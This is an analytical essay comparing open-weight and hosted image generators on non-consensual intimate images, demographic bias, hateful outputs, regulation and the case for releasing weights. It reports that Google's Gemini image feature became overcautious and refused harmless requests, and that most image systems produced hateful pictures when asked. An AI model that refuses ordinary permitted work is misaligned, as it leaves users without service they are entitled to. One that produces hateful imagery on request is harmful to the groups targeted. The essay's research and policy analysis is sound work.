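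Civitai's *Policy Update* of 22 May 2025 announced the removal of all models and images of real people, including those suitable for all ages. Civitai said it had to make the change to continue talks with specialist payment companies. It also cited new American and European rules, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. At the end of 2024, the site hosted about 34,000 adapters that copied a real person. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, another sharing site, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure.

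In July 2025, Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom, just as new duties under the country's Online Safety Act to keep children away from pornography took effect. Civitai said it could not manage the burden of complying. The block covered the whole site, including harmless models for generating landscapes, but Civitai deleted nothing, and UK visitors could get around the block with software that hides their location.

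By then, many of the banned models had reappeared elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a group that copied more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face. The group began organising on Discord earlier in May, after Civitai indicated that pressure from payment processors was forcing it to change its content rules. The work sped up after Civitai announced the ban and gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files.

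That is roughly 15% of the earlier 34,000, though the total had probably changed by May. Some of the other 85% may be gone, and the rest may be on other sites, private servers or people's own computers, since nobody could recall copies users had already downloaded.

The ban therefore made the models harder to find but didn't eliminate them. Civitai had offered search, sample pictures and image generation in the browser, so a casual user may well have given up when these disappeared. The number of surviving files doesn't show how many people use them. Researchers would need to count the pictures people made before and after the ban to find out whether it reduced abuse, but people who generate pictures at home leave no public record. Some users may also have switched to tools that need only a single photograph.

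Nearly all the adapters of real people reproduced women's likenesses, so the ban targeted a harm that fell mainly on women. It didn't apply to popular checkpoints that draw an unnamed "woman" nude and a "man" in professional clothes, and it didn't address ordinary demographic skew.

### Laws on intimate images

American and British laws on intimate images mostly regulate the people who make or share the images and the sites that host them. These laws place few duties on the developer of a general image model.

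In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic AI-generated one. Since May 2026, websites that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Because the Act covers images and not the tools that produce them, a victim could probably have an adapter's sample images removed but not the adapter itself. The Act also doesn't punish someone who makes an image without publishing it or threatening to.

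The law in England and Wales covers more of the process. Sharing an intimate image without consent has been an offence in its current form since January 2024, and the offence covers images that only appear to show the person. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create such a fake of an adult or to ask someone else to create one, and these offences took effect in February 2026. The offence of asking could apply to requests that people post on Civitai and 4chan, if they ask for a picture and not just a model.

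The UK's Online Safety Act requires websites that host users' content to assess the risk of illegal material and remove it when they become aware of it. Websites that allow pornography must also check visitors' ages. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. These duties can apply to foreign sites with UK users, which is why Civitai had to choose between complying and leaving the UK.

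The British government has also tried to regulate the models themselves. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed to criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse material. Such a law could apply to an adapter that nobody had used yet. It would be harder to apply to a general-purpose checkpoint that can be misused, because the offence depends on what the model is made for.

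### What the EU AI Act says about bias

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that people build with them. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI includes any methods for detecting "identifiable biases" in the training data. The authorities can request this documentation, but the developer doesn't have to publish it. The Act sets no limit on how skewed the output may be.

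The EU AI Act exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence from its documentation duty, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for that summary covers the sources of the data and the removal of illegal content, but not which groups the pictures show.

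The exemption makes the definition of "open source" legally important, as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) noted in *Rethinking open source generative AI* before the Act took effect. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use, so the FLUX non-commercial licence would not qualify. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the FLUX.2 Dev version also lacks approval from the Open Source Initiative, whose list of open-source licences is widely used. Black Forest Labs could therefore have to document its bias checks for a non-commercial model but not for one under Apache 2.0, although far more people are free to build on the Apache model.

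These duties rarely pass to people who fine-tune a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A photographer who trains an adapter on 50 portraits uses a tiny fraction of that, and so would not normally take on these duties even if the adapter greatly changes who appears in the pictures.

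The Act's strongest provisions on bias apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. A program that draws illustrations doesn't normally count as high-risk. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main high-risk duties to December 2027. They also agreed to ban AI practices that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

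| Rules | Who has the duty | What they cover | Demographic bias in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish images; websites | Intimate images without consent | Not covered |
| Offences in England and Wales | People who create, request or share images | Intimate images without consent | Not covered |
| UK Online Safety Act | Websites and apps | Illegal content; children's access to pornography | Not covered |
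| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | Documentation, copyright, training summary | Methods for detecting bias in the data; most open-source models exempt |
| EU AI Act, marking of AI images | Providers of image generators | Machine-readable marks on images | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers of those systems | Data quality, testing, human oversight | Data checks, but few image generators qualify |

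The duty to mark images also applies to open-source systems. Viewers can learn from a mark that a picture of a doctor came from a model, but not that the model draws nearly every doctor as a man.

Some developers exclude Europe from their licences. Tencent's licence for HunyuanImage 3.0 doesn't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). People there have no permission to use the model, but a copy of the weights would still work there.

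## Open and closed systems compared

In studies that test both hosted image services and open-weight models, neither kind is clearly less skewed in who it depicts, and the direction of the skew depends on the provider. Hosted services produce somewhat fewer hateful images when prompted for them, but most of that advantage comes from one OpenAI model.

These studies usually compare an open-weight model on its own with a complete service that may rewrite prompts and filter images. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), for example, audited 27 systems, 18 of them with public weights. It ran the open-weight models at their default settings and used the others as their providers deployed them. Such a comparison reflects what users get but can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the surrounding software.

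### Who appears in ordinary pictures

Hosted services can lean towards either gender. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that two Stable Diffusion models favoured men, while OpenAI's DALL-E generated more women than men in most tests. Meta's Emu was more balanced. Hammad and Sowah noticed that OpenAI was changing their prompts before generating the images, which may explain the lean towards women. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examined 3,200 images generated by Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 from four neutral prompts for a person, and found that the two systems could be biased in opposite directions.

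In a small extra test, Gupta and Brown compared their four versions of Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five occupations. The Stable Diffusion models drew men 84.5% of the time, and GPT-image-1 did so 68.5% of the time. Gupta and Brown call the effect small because a standard measure of effect size came to 0.080, but that measure is low partly because only 100 of the images came from GPT-image-1. Users would notice a gap of 16 points.

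The comparison is also uneven because GPT-image-1 received one wording of each prompt, while the other models received five. Gupta and Brown also chose the occupations on which Stable Diffusion was most stereotyped, which favours any model they compare it with. Stable Diffusion drew at least 94% men for programmers, construction workers, firefighters and engineers, so its average of 84.5% across five occupations suggests that it usually drew women for the fifth. If so, a lower overall share of men doesn't necessarily mean less bias.

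One open-weight model and one hosted model showed almost the same racial disparity. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) used prompts that specified people by surname, occupation or place, and compared the apparent race of the people in the images with census data. For both the open-weight Flux Schnell and Google's hosted Imagen 4 Fast, about 31% of the images would have to change racial category to match the census. Another open-weight model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, was the furthest from the census. Imagen overrepresented white people in images of occupations, and it underrepresented Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%.

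Small differences between systems may also mean little to viewers. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) tested Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and three open-weight models, and asked people to judge the images for bias. The usual automatic measures agreed only partly with those judgements.

### Photos, storyboards and comics

The largest apparent advantage for open-weight models comes from a KAIST study in South Korea, but that advantage is probably misleading. Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, used 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean. Each prompt describes two people without specifying which of them did something. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi with an app, and one of them is struggling.

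One study compared four proprietary models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, with the open-weight FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion XL. Each model generated a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic from each prompt, and a researcher labelled each image as following a stereotype, reversing it or staying neutral. The proprietary models followed the stereotype in 25.9% of photos, and their rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. The open-weight models followed it in 3–4% of images in every format.

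The table gives plain averages of the rates for each model and language, which differ slightly from those headline figures.

| Models | Format | Follows stereotype | Reverses it | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Photo | 26% | 11% | 62% |
| Proprietary | Storyboard | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Proprietary | Comic | 44% | 37% | 18% |
| Open-weight | Photo | 3% | 2% | 95% |
| Open-weight | Storyboard | 4% | 3% | 93% |
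| Open-weight | Comic | 4% | 4% | 92% |

Park and colleagues attribute the low rates of the open-weight models largely to their failure to follow instructions. Some of their images for Korean prompts showed unrelated food. If an image leaves out the struggle with an app, it can't show the grandfather as the one struggling. In both groups of models, 59% of the images that took a side followed the stereotype, though for the open-weight models that is only 32 of 54 images. The two open-weight models are also older than the proprietary ones. Newer open-weight models such as Qwen-Image follow prompts better and would probably take sides more often.

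The same calculation changes how to interpret the increase in stereotyped images from photos to comics. A photo can show two people standing by a taxi, but a comic has to tell the story, so it usually shows which of them is struggling. Reversed stereotypes therefore became more common too. Among the proprietary models' images that showed either the stereotype or its reverse, 70% of photos followed the stereotype, compared with 54% of comics. The models produced more stereotyped images when making comics, but that isn't evidence of a stronger preference for the stereotype.

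Counting roles misses some of the bias in these stories. In the pictures, a truck driver who failed to help with a fundraiser was shown as confused and incompetent, while an optometrist who failed was shown as too busy. Some comics included narration rejecting a stereotype, or ended with a moral, but still showed the characters in stereotyped ways. Park and colleagues suggest that the providers' safety training may be why the comics included these messages.

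### Hateful pictures on request

*AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often image systems produce hateful pictures in which animals or a toy character stand in for a targeted group. Of 14,250 requests, 88.3% produced a hateful image. All the requests were variations on 65 source scenes, so the rate applies to these scenes, not to hateful requests in general.

| Model | Weights | Hateful images per text request | Hateful images per editing request |
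|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Public | 99.3% | 87.6% |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Public | 98.7% | 88.0% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Public | 97.8% | Not tested |
| FLUX.2 Dev | Public | 94.0% | 80.0% |
| Seedream 5.0 | Private | 98.7% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Private | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Private | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| GPT Image 2 | Private | 66.6% | 68.0% |

For text requests, the open-weight models average 97% and the private ones 90%. Without GPT Image 2, the private average rises to 98%. Keeping weights private therefore made a difference only where the provider had a stricter safeguard.

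Even that safeguard let most requests through. GPT Image 2 produced a picture for 56% of English text requests and 77% of Chinese ones, and all of these pictures were hateful. It returned no picture for a third of text requests overall. Most of these were probably refusals, though Chu and colleagues warn that some may have failed for other reasons.

The open-weight models almost always returned a picture. Chu and colleagues accessed them through hosting companies, which could have blocked the requests but evidently blocked few or none.

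Hosted services could catch more hateful images with existing methods. Chu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight language model that can read images, to recognise such images. It caught 97.2% of them in a test, compared with 76.1% for the best existing detector they tried. A provider could run such a detector on every picture it generates, whereas the user of a downloaded image model could leave it out.

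### Stereotypes that the service adds

Hosted services can also introduce bias when they rewrite prompts. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) examined the rewriting in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. Users typically can't turn it off, and the web versions don't show them the rewritten prompt. The researchers wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and sent each one both without a location and in 31 combinations of language and place.

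For each place $c$, they measured how far the rewritten prompt had moved from the rewritten prompt with no location:

$$1 - \cos(e_0, e_c)$$

Here $e_0$ and $e_c$ are vectors that represent the meaning of the two rewritten texts, and the score is zero if they point in the same direction. The United States had the lowest scores in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), so its rewritten texts were closest to the default. Finland had the highest, up to 0.47. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, because a living room in Finland may look different.

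The vocabulary is better evidence of stereotyping. For Swiss and Nordic places, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77–96% of rewritten prompts, whatever the topic. The rewriters added snow and birch to prompts about Finnish politics and advertising, pyramids and sphinxes to prompts about Egypt, and sombreros and cactuses to prompts about Mexico.

Urman and colleagues tested whether GPT-Image-1.5's prompt rewriting changed the pictures by giving the original and rewritten prompts to two open-weight models, FLUX.2 Dev and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures. Kangaroos became typical of the pictures for Australia, and cobblestones and pubs of those for the United Kingdom, only after rewriting. Any added detail would change the pictures somewhat, but the details added here were recognisable clichés.

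The models also produced stereotypes without the rewriting. Given the original prompts for India, they drew bindis and dhotis, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. This part of the study covered four English-speaking settings and one rewriter. A smaller follow-up on Switzerland suggested the same pattern.

Prompt-rewriting tools for open-weight models could add the same clichés, but anyone running the weights can skip the rewriting. When a developer also publishes the rewriter, as Baidu did, outsiders can test it for as long as they like. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's image system, but the company stopped giving access to its rewritten prompts.

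### A correction that Google could withdraw

Google paused the Gemini app's generation of pictures of people in February 2024, about three weeks after the feature began. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported on 22 February that the pause followed objections from critics, including Elon Musk, to historically inaccurate pictures of people of colour.

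Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that someone who asked for football players wouldn't see only one ethnicity, but it had failed to allow for prompts that clearly called for particular people. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

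Google began letting Gemini generate pictures of people again about six months later. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the announcement to 28 August. Google's *New in Gemini* describes a gradual return, starting with paying subscribers using English, with a new image model and improved tests.

A downloaded model with the same tuning would have stayed in circulation, but users who wanted accurate historical scenes could have retrained it or gone back to an earlier version. With the hosted service, one company's mistake affected every user at once. The pause also affected everyone at once, including users whose requests had been working.

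Google was also under unusual pressure to act because anyone could share a single absurd picture of a historical figure. Ordinary skew doesn't produce pictures like that, so a provider may be able to fix it but have little reason to do so quickly.

### The case for releasing weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI systems, ranging from fully closed to fully open, with hosted and downloadable systems in between. As systems become more open, outsiders can study them better, but developers find it harder to control the risks. A year later, Kapoor and colleagues described the benefits and risks of making model weights public in more detail.

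One benefit of public weights is outside auditing. Researchers can examine a model's internal values and repeat an old test on exactly the same model, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. Urman and colleagues relied on open-weight models to isolate the effect of a hosted service's prompt rewriting.

Some audits don't need public weights. Researchers have counted the people in images from DALL-E, Imagen and Gemini without them. But some questions about bias require the training data as well as the weights. A law or contract could give auditors access to a hosted system's weights and data without publishing either, though the auditors would have that access only as long as the arrangement lasted.

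A second benefit of public weights is that people can correct a model for their own needs, though the correction helps only those who install it. A school, for example, might adjust a model to show a more balanced mix of scientists in its teaching materials. Users of hosted services can ask for diversity in the prompt, but the results are unpredictable. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and three models they class as open in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*. Some systems produced more diverse images, some overcorrected until the people were unrealistically uniform, and some barely changed. The main advantage of public weights is therefore that users can still modify the model when prompting fails.

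The third argument concerns who decides how images portray groups of people. Solaiman points out that large developers are often in Western countries while people use their systems worldwide, so a few companies can impose their cultural values. Kapoor and colleagues add that many products built on one model may share its failures, and that models people can customise should give more varied results. The clichés that hosted rewriters add are evidence for this concern.

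Open release gives more people control over image models, but not necessarily the people depicted in the images. On Civitai, where anyone can publish a model, the most popular checkpoints tended to depict women nude. Users could make more varied models, and some surely did, but those were not the most popular.

### Whether only added risk counts

Supporters of open release often argue that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do:

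$$\text{marginal risk} = \text{risk with the release} - \text{risk at the baseline}$$

The baseline for judging an open model's added risk could be the web, older software or a hosted model. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating that risk: identify the threat, assess the existing risk, assess the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state the assumptions. They found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked had left out part of this analysis.

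The approach doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software and simpler AI tools already existed, and one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open-weight models made it much easier for people without technical skill to make such images of a specific person.

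Critics object that the baseline moves if each open-weight release is judged against the previous one, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a "slippery slope". For example, if reviewers accept any release that adds less than 10% to a risk, ten releases in a row that each add 5% would all pass, but together they would raise the risk by 63%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies don't share a baseline, since some compare a new model with their own previous one and others with competitors' models.

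A fixed baseline, such as the situation before any open-weight image model existed, would answer the first objection, but it would overstate the benefit of refusing a new release, because the old models would still be available. Reviewers need this comparison to judge how much risk has accumulated, and a comparison with the models already available to judge the effect of the next release.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts marginal risk as a way to set priorities, but argues that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm will follow, partly because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections. It proposes setting agreed triggers for new evaluations and applying the most intensive checks to open-weight models that outperform the best closed ones.

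Kapoor and colleagues designed their framework for deliberate misuse, so it doesn't directly cover demographic skew. If someone applied it to skew, the amount an open model added at release might be close to zero, since hosted services are skewed too. But if a hosted provider improved its service every year, the gap between it and an unchanged download would grow, so the comparison would need repeating for as long as people used the old model.

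### The case against releasing weights

Opponents of release argue that nobody can monitor a downloaded model. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, but warn against assuming that a hosted release is safe, because its safeguards can also fail. The hateful pictures that Gemini and Seedream produced support that warning. Monitoring also helps with demographic skew only if the provider counts who appears in the images and acts on the results. Studies of hosted services find skews that the providers could have measured themselves, so the providers either aren't counting or have accepted the results.

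A developer can't patch copies of a model it has already released, but a hosted provider can change or suspend its service, as Google did when it paused Gemini's generation of images of people. A provider can also suddenly make a service worse, and users can't keep the old version. A publisher who has tested one checkpoint and found it acceptable may prefer a model that never changes.

Staged release partly answers both arguments. The developer first offers a model to a limited group, or as a hosted service, and releases more only after studying how people use it. Solaiman cites GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019. An image developer could use the hosted stage to learn what people request, count how often different groups of people appear in the results, and correct the weights before publishing them.

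Staged release works only if the weights stay private during the hosted stage. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, but someone leaked the weights after 12 days. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. Even a complete hosted stage can't show how people will fine-tune the model, because they can't yet retrain it freely.

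The third argument is that much of the harm falls on people who never chose to use the tool. A woman whose face appears in a sexual image had no say in the model's release and gained nothing from it, and it makes little difference to her that the same weights help researchers. This is the strongest argument against release, especially for intimate images, where the victim is identifiable and the added risk is well documented.

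Kapoor and colleagues reply that the general models already run on laptops and phones, so stopping their spread isn't feasible. They recommend acting against models made specifically for such images and against sites that distribute the results. They are probably right about models already in circulation, but their reply doesn't answer the objection for a new, more capable model. Acting against specialised models also has limits, since users copied thousands of adapters to Hugging Face when Civitai banned them.

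Demographic skew also affects people who never used the tool, such as a girl whose schoolbooks show only male engineers. This problem applies to hosted services almost as much as to open models. Solaiman notes that the people most affected by AI systems rarely work at the companies that make them, and argues that they should be able to shape these systems or opt out. Neither form of release currently lets them do so. The girl's parents could at least complain to the company behind a hosted service, which could change the model for everyone, but if the publisher used a downloaded model, they would have to persuade the publisher.
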